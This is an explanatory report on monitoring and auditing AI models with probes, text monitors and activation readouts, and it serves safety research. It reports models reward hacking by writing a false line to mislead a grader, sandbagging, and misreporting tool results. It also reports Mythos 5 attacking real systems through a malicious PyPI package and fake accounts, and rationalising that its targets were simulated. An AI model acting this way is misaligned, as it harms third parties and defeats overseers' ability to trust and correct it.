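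### The case for text monitors

A text monitor can be useful without reading the model's written reasoning. The news site Forkast, citing Astra's system card, reports that monitors that saw only the model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol. Companies can also check an agent's reports against a record of its actions, as Zhang and colleagues did with everyday tasks. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

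Text monitors also handle some unfamiliar inputs better. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, and the team attributes language models' greater robustness to their generality. A text monitor can identify the sentence or command that triggered an alert for a reviewer to check. Customers of closed models can use one too, and it doesn't need retraining whenever the monitored model changes.

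Cost is the main drawback. OpenAI says it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools, and that this takes significant computing power. A company with a smaller budget could run a probe on everything and use the text monitor only on what the probe flags, but the text monitor would then never check anything the probe missed. If the company has good reason to trust its text monitor more, it should also run that monitor on steps where a miss could do serious harm, whatever the probe's score.

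### Thresholds, alarms and revalidation

A threshold implies a relative weight for false alarms and missed attacks, even if the company never calculates it. Kramár and colleagues explicitly gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. In the example of a million steps, suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. It produces 1,070 alarms instead of 10,089 but misses 20 more bad steps. The looser threshold requires about 451 extra reviews for each additional bad step it catches. At $5 per review, the looser threshold is worthwhile only if catching a bad step saves more than about $2,250.

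The company should set the threshold using its own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two of their text-only designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On live traffic, the designs refused only 0.073% and 0.038%, but they could as easily exceed 0.1% on a product whose users ask about medicine or network security.

A reviewer needs evidence that can show whether an alarm is correct. If the alarm is about a false report of finished work, the reviewer can check the record of the model's tool calls. When the model may have lied about its own goals, rereading the transcript may add nothing, so it is best to treat the alarm as a reason to run more tests. Another language model can do the first round of review, but if it shares the detector's blind spots, it will make the same mistakes.

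The company must also decide how to respond to an alarm. Blocking the request is the safest response to an attack, but also the one that most annoys users when the alarm is false. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic reduces the annoyance by having an older Claude model answer the blocked request. Help Net Security reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and cites Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks can't confirm that claim by itself, because it could mean that the detector makes fewer false alarms or that it misses more attacks.

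Blocking every flagged step is impractical for agents on long jobs. If false alarms were independent, a 1% false-positive rate per step would stop 87% of innocent 200-step jobs at least once, and even a 0.05% rate would stop nearly one in ten. It makes more sense to hold only the steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion, until they pass a second check. The company can log weaker alarms and escalate a job when several build up.

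Like a steering direction, a probe has to be rebuilt when the model changes, and it then needs a new threshold. The company can reuse its labelled requests, but labels for lies may depend on what the old model believed. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and found that results could vary substantially, even with the same training method. Each retrained probe therefore needs its own test, then a period of running on live traffic without affecting responses, before it can block anything. For text monitors, OpenAI has released evaluations that track how monitorable a model's reasoning is over time. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable, so a company should check whether its detector was used in training the new version.

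Between updates, the company can count the detector's alarms but not the bad cases it misses. In the example, the detector passed 989,911 steps, ten of which were bad. Reading 10,000 of those steps at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the bad ones. A better check is to plant known bad cases regularly and count how many the detector flags. The result is still imprecise. If the detector catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

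## Using internal evidence in audits and incident investigations

An auditor can use an internal signal that is too error-prone for live monitoring. A live monitor has to judge a million steps a day, and someone has to deal with every mistake, whereas an auditor may spend a week on one strange transcript. If the signal suggests ten explanations and nine are wrong, the tenth can still justify the week's work, provided the auditor can recognise it as the right one.

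The auditor usually starts where the model did something odd, guesses at a cause from the features active at that point or from another readout, and tests the guess by steering the model. The last check should use a different method, such as rewording the prompt or searching the training data. This check is tempting to skip when a readout fits what the auditor already suspected.

### Audits with a known answer

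Researchers can test auditing methods on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a fault, without telling the auditors what the fault is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses this model and describes its training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). Some of these preferences are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Its underlying goal was to please the reward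 model, even when the reward model was wrong.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it. The successful teams provoked odd behaviour, searched the training data and used SAE features, which could lead them from a suspicious reply to training documents about the biases of reward models. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise can't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

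Later work by Bricken and colleagues suggests that the SAE's training data mattered a great deal. When they gave the investigation to an AI agent, it succeeded with an SAE trained on the same texts as the model organism, but failed with one trained on texts that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE used this way may be little more than an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents. Such a tool is still useful to a developer, who has the documents, but much less useful to anyone else.

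In December 2025, AISI reported a game in which one team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, and another team tried to tell them from ordinary models using behavioural tests, internal signals or further training. The second team couldn't do so reliably. The sandbagging models avoided detection in the behavioural tests by imitating a weaker model. Training on a correct demonstration revealed their hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

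AuditBench (2026) used a collection of models with planted faults to test whether tools help an AI agent carry out a whole investigation. Tools that read the model's internals did not clearly help the agent more than tools that only question the model. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent, which still had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

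### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE can only describe an activation with the features in its dictionary, and someone then has to interpret their labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces ordinary sentences instead. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a request to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, gets only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the rebuilt version, training tries to make the average error small:

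$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - R(z)\|^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variation explained, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with more reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activations more accurately.

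This loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the team first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a given text. This brought the fraction explained to 0.3 or 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions get their readable style from those summaries and may also reflect some of Opus's assumptions about how a model thinks.

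The verbaliser sometimes generates false claims. For example, given activations from a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Its claims about a text's theme were right more often than its claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The team uses these patterns to decide which claims to trust, but the patterns come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model believes or intends, and nobody has measured how often the verbaliser is wrong about that.

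A verbaliser is a complete language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, whereas a probe is too simple to do much of that. The two copies might also develop a private code, in which wording means one thing to a reader and something else to the reconstructor. The team found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

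The amount of text the verbaliser generates limits how much of a transcript an auditor can examine. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover transcripts longer than this in full, and agents produce much longer ones.

They tested the method on the model with the hidden goal, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time they trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text without the invented documents. The agent could find the root cause using only the NLA and conversation with the model. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE didn't reliably help in any set-up. It had a feature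 for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the model's other habits.

The result is impressive, but the NLA's two halves started as copies of the altered model, so the verbaliser had itself learned from the invented documents and may have been repeating them instead of reading them from the activation. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku would help show which it was doing. The grading may also have favoured the NLA, because the team added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals after deciding that the earlier rules undervalued it. The NLA's benefit disappeared when the agent could search the early training texts that contained the documents, where it often found them almost at once by searching for "reward model". The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

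The choice of layer also mattered. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not the reward model behind them, so an auditor who read only that output would have missed the main finding.

### From an odd reply to its cause

Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For example, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

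The model seemed to persistently represent the user's real first language as something other than English. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such examples. This is the best-confirmed case in this section because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA described the activations correctly.

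In another case, Opus 4.6 may have lied about a tool's result. A user asked it to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An attribution method based on SAE features supported part of this account, indicating that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied more on its own result. An auditor who considered only the word "deception" might have reported that the model planned to deceive the user. The reply may still have been misleading, since the model had instructions to report the tool's results accurately.

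In the third case, the team used steering to test one of the NLA's descriptions. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned it repeatedly. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, which is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

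The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, found something similar but more worrying. During training, the model was instructed to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't explain the line, but the NLA's descriptions presented it as a trick to mislead the grader. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A text monitor could have caught the false line from the code alone, but the NLA's descriptions added a probable motive.

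### Whether the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this. This matters in an audit because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass and then behave differently with customers. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning in the transcript never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

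Nobody can check an NLA's description against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious that it was being tested, then checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed test awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion.

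The comparison with real use is thinner than it sounds. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, or 4%, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so 5% isn't a very firm dividing line. The counting rule is also sensitive to small errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware:

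$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

The other two changes give more reason to trust the measure. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the reading on all six evaluations the team tried, and steering it away lowered the reading. The team also rewrote prompts to resemble real requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. This did not raise the reading on any of eleven evaluations, though several of the drops were within the noise.

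The numbers still don't measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly voiced, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long. Nine of the sixteen evaluations measured capability, and a model may recognise a well-known coding benchmark without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty.

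Before a release, the company needs to know whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests the ordinary test results made it look somewhat safer than it was. But suppressing these representations can also damage the model in ways unrelated to awareness, so an auditor needs to compare the result with the effect of changing the model's internal activations by the same amount in a random direction.

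In April 2026, Anthropic described emotion vectors, which are directions that correspond to emotions such as calm and desperation. It used them to apply the same approach to another possible cause of misbehaviour. In a blackmail scenario, turning up desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail, as the desperation feature did in Claude Haiku 4.5, and turning up calm made it less likely. An auditor can use such a vector to see how a model might behave under pressure that the test prompts don't create, but not to explain blackmail that occurred without steering.

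### Words the model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a narrower reading than an NLA but leaves less room for fabrication. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is designed to detect the concepts that a model is poised to put into words at a given moment, even if it never does. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the team measured the causal effect of activations on the model's eventual output and averaged it over many contexts.

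The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Let $\ell_v$ be the model's later score for using the word $v$. In simplified form, the lens calculates a direction for that word and then reads an activation along it:

$$\mathbf{j}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right], \qquad \text{reading}_v = \mathbf{j}_v \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

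Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In three contexts, a small increase in the first number raises the score for "test" at rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, while a small increase in the second changes it at rates of 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The average rates are 0.8 and 0, so an activation of (2, 3) has a "test" reading of 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 1.6. If the reading is high in a transcript where the model never mentions a test, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

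The example also shows that averaging can hide an effect. In the first context, the second number pushed the model towards saying "test", but the lens gives it no weight because it had the opposite effect elsewhere. The lens could likewise miss a concept that affects the output only in unusual situations, which are often the ones an auditor cares about. The rates also describe small changes, so they may not hold for large ones. A reading for a word doesn't show how the model would have used it. "Test" might lead to "this is a test" or "run the unit tests".

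A clean reading is also weak evidence of innocence because, according to the paper, most of the model's processing lies outside the concepts the lens can read. The paper compares those concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can report and reason with. A habit from training could presumably operate outside them without ever becoming something the model is ready to put into words. The lens may still be the easier method for others to check. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer by a company that hosts open models, reproduces a small example on one of them. This shows that outsiders can use the technique, though it can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude.

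### The attack on PyPI

A much harder test of activation readouts came in 2026, when Anthropic had to explain attacks its models had carried out on real systems. The attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

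On 30 July, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, it published a longer investigation and withdrew that judgement. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. The table gives some of its evidence on Mythos 5. The T-lens, in the second-to-last row, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

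| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | The model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of actions |
| Showing each tool output separately to other copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems |
| Asking whether its actions could cause real harm | It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers described as private |
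| Rerunning the decision to attack with more realistic evidence | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| T-lens | Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA | Of 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) carried a signal that it was real |

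The first four rows support most of the conclusion and require no access to activations. The model could recognise the evidence when shown each piece alone, but not after it had committed to a plan. Making the environment look more real changed its written output more than its actions. It abandoned the original upload only when a line of output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

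The behaviour doesn't show whether the model privately doubted its own story. The last two rows are the only direct evidence on this, and both are weak. The T-lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points. The NLA's 19% has no matching figure from a run in which the internet really was simulated, so it's unclear how many such signals to expect from a model that sincerely believes in the simulation. At one point, the reasoning called a payment page simulated while the NLA described it as a real checkout page from Stripe, a payment company, which it was. The activation may have represented only what the page looked like, not a belief about the whole environment.

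Anthropic also ran the NLA on answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalising, such as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the NLA may just have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

A second case had a better comparison. An unreleased research model had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would stop, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually by arguing the target was simulated. The NLA's output showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison used only the remaining 15 answers,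 though, none would show the sign about half the time even if it were equally common in both groups.

In a third case, internal evidence was hardly necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, but it had assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model accessed the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining runs it only read pages or data. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

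Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and weakly suggestive, and puts more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to questions. That ranking is a little odd, since the written reasoning misled the company in July, but a person can at least check reasoning against actions. The internal signals agreed with the behavioural experiments, which made Anthropic somewhat more confident, but the case would be much the same without the signals.

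Uses of a model's internals that take less compute look better here than readings of its beliefs. Anthropic ran its misuse classifiers, which use probe scores, on the models' actions alone. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts, and one flag is enough to end a session. The classifiers detect the attack itself, so they work whether or not the model thinks the target is real. They also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, which is why the company leaves them off in legitimate security exercises.

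The model's reasoning could make monitoring worse. One of Anthropic's text monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic also used text to find the incidents. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. An NLA uses 500 tokens per activation, which is too many for a search of that size.

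### A second incident and a second investigator

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, and this time the internet access was deliberate. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

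The two organisations investigated separately and published on the same day in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The experiments used the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions and simulated replications of the test. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier actions to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but that the rate of attacks didn't fall.

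Anthropic's replays support the same conclusion. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

So an outside investigator, through experiments on the model's behaviour, reached much the same view of it as Anthropic had in September. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company that follows this advice can act without establishing what the model actually believed.

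### Effects on training and release

The clearest practical result of this work is the discovery of the faulty training data that caused Opus 4.6 to switch languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits. No published account shows that a finding from activations stopped a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that it did so because of the model's skill at hacking, not its alignment.

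Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. By its account, it based the choice on test scores and employees' experience, and its audits before release found no sign of misalignment this severe.

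The follow-up work also relied on behaviour. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training, trained it further with more of these tasks, and had another model grade how biased its reasoning was from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The further-trained version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Nobody has reported whether the internal signs of doubt and rationalisation also fell. If they stayed the same while the written reasoning improved, that would be a reason to suspect training changed what the models write more than how they decide.

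Almost all the internal evidence in these cases comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI attack, as well as code and trained NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can therefore read the reasoning and test the method on other models, but they can't rerun the NLA on Mythos 5. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to independently investigate the four incidents in Anthropic's tests, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic describes access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, but doesn't mention activations. METR may therefore be able to test claims about what the models did more thoroughly than claims about what they represented internally.

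## What companies, auditors and regulators would need

An auditor can follow up a doubtful internal signal with other tests. But a company that edits a feature in a hiring tool, or uses a probe to detect when an agent is lying, needs evidence that the method works before using it, because it will rely on the method in thousands of decisions that nobody reviews. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warns other developers that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

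### A test to pass before relying on a feature

The company should first write down the behaviour it wants to control and how much of it is tolerable. "Less bias" is too vague to test, so the limit should be specific, such as a gap of no more than 2 percentage points between identical CVs.

The tolerance has to cover both how often a model rejects harmless requests and how often it goes along with harmful ones. Anthropic recommends measuring both. A company may still accept many errors of one kind to avoid the other. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says the company wants "zero tolerance" for help with biological weapons, so it accepts enough false alarms that biologists joke about how restrictive its classifiers are.

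The evidence should come from tests of the model the company will use, on the tasks it will perform. A published result on another model is a good reason to try a method, but directions and thresholds don't carry over between models.

The company should also compare the method with a simpler one, such as a prompt, a text monitor or blanking out names, on the same cases and at the same permitted rate of false alarms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only if those fail.

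Before deploying the method, the company needs to measure what else the method changes and how often it errs when the behaviour is as rare as in the product. The company has to repeat all of these measurements when it changes the model, and some of them when it changes the prompt or starts serving a different group of customers.

The company should also name a person who receives the alarms and can halt an agent, withdraw an edit or delay a release without permission from the team responsible for the launch. Its records should let an outsider retrace each decision, so they should include the test cases, the model version, the threshold with a date showing it was set before the test, and every alarm with the company's response.

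The table applies these requirements to Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit and to the best published probes for deception.

| Requirement | Hiring edit | Deception monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stated behaviour and tolerance | Easy to state as a maximum gap between identical CVs | Possible for knowing falsehoods, but harder to apply |
| Evidence on the model's own conduct | Good for four open models, and a company can repeat it | Good for agents with instructions to misbehave, thin for unprompted lies |
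| Comparison with simpler methods | Better than anti-bias instructions; the company still has to try blanking out names | Better than text monitors in some agent tests, but no better than asking the model about hidden goals |
| Side effects | Small loss of general knowledge, and unexplained changes in the overall acceptance rate | None on the output if it only logs, but false alarms interrupt work if it blocks |
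| Error rates at real frequencies | Needs a larger test with the exact prompt and real applicants | No published figures from a live product |
| Revalidation | New directions for each model, then the same name test | New probe and threshold, and possibly new labels |
| Person with power to act | For the company to appoint | For the company to appoint |
| Records an outsider can check | CVs and decisions, which anyone can rerun with access to the tool | Scores that an outsider can't reproduce without the company's help |

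### Where the two examples fall short

The hiring edit mostly needs a bigger test. Let $n$ be the number of matched pairs and $q$ the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. If the gap is small, its 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

Suppose the two CVs get different decisions in 10% of pairs. With 222 pairs, the number Karvonen and Marks had for each prompt, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. Even if the measured gap were zero, the real gap could be about twice the 2-point tolerance. To bring the margin down to 1 point, the company needs about 3,800 pairs. It can generate names automatically, but it also needs plenty of different CVs, because tests that reuse the same CV aren't independent.

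The company also has to check that the edited model still ranks stronger candidates higher, and that criteria such as employment gaps don't unfairly disadvantage a group. Both are ordinary tasks for a recruitment department, and neither requires knowing what the model represents as true. A company that runs an open model could realistically complete the whole list.

A deception monitor is harder to pass, although the numbers look modest at first. Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that its monitor catches at least 90% of lies. A monitor with a recall of exactly 90% would catch 29 lies in a row less than 5% of the time:

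$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

So catching 29 lies out of 29 would be enough. To be equally sure that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, the company needs about 30,000 innocent steps without an alarm. A product that handles a million steps a day produces that many in under an hour.

The 29 lies are hard to obtain. The company's own model has to tell them without being instructed to lie, and someone has to establish that it believed otherwise. Zhang and colleagues had 37 deceptive runs for their test on everyday tasks, but they labelled the runs by behaviour and ran the probe on a different model from the one that produced them. A company can plant lies instead, but the result then applies only to similar lies.

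This shortage affects most of the other requirements too. Without labelled examples of lies, the company can't measure recall, compare the probe fairly with a text monitor, or find out whether a retrained probe still works.

Labelling is easier if the company chooses a narrower target, such as reports of actions that don't appear in the agent's log, which it could label in bulk. But a program that compares the report with the log would catch the same cases, so the probe might add nothing. Internal monitors are generally easiest to validate on behaviour that companies can already check in other ways. For now, a company could reasonably use a deception probe to choose which transcripts people read first, alongside a random sample, but not to conclude that a model is honest.

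### What a business customer can ask for

A developer can apply this test itself because it has the weights, the activations and the training records. A business that runs an open model has the weights and activations but rarely the training records, so it can build a probe or edit the model but may struggle to find out where a fault came from. Most business customers pay to use a closed model through an interface that returns only its output, so they can't measure anything inside it.

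These customers can still test outcomes, such as decisions on matched CVs, but they can only learn about the model's internals from what the provider will put in writing.

Specific questions are more useful than asking whether the provider uses interpretability. A provider could truthfully answer yes because its researchers once studied an older model. A customer could ask:

- Which behaviours do you monitor on our traffic, and does the detector read activations or text?
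- What are its recall and false-positive rate on traffic like ours, how many cases are those figures based on, and did you fix the threshold before the test?
- How does it compare with a text monitor on the same cases?
- Who sees an alarm, when will we hear about it, and what happens to the request in the meantime?
- How much notice will we get before you change the model or its safeguards, and can we keep the old version while we rerun our tests?
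- Has an outside evaluator checked your answers, and could you have stopped it from publishing?

The customer should also ask which traffic the safeguard covers, because an accuracy figure wouldn't reveal that some conversations were never checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

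A provider may have good reasons to withhold some of the answers. For example, an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can practise staying below it. The customer could then ask whether an independent evaluator has seen the figures and published a conclusion.

### What outside reviewers can check

Outside reviewers have had very different amounts of access. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the reviewers got access to models and their raw chains of thought, so they could check the models' written reasoning against their actions without interpretability tools.

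Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on much less material in a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

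Reviewers who have only a company's report can test its argument but not its evidence. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend) rests on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Evidence from activations would mainly come in through the alignment assessment, no part of which reviewers can rerun from the report alone.

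The same section lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers can identify such a weakness from the text alone, but they would need to run tests or readouts themselves to find out how serious it is.

Auditors who get more access may be unable to publish the evidence they rely on. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted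 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say so publicly and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers still can't check the estimate.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The same conflict could arise over interpretability, because a developer might regard a probe's training data or a finding about how its model works as a trade secret.

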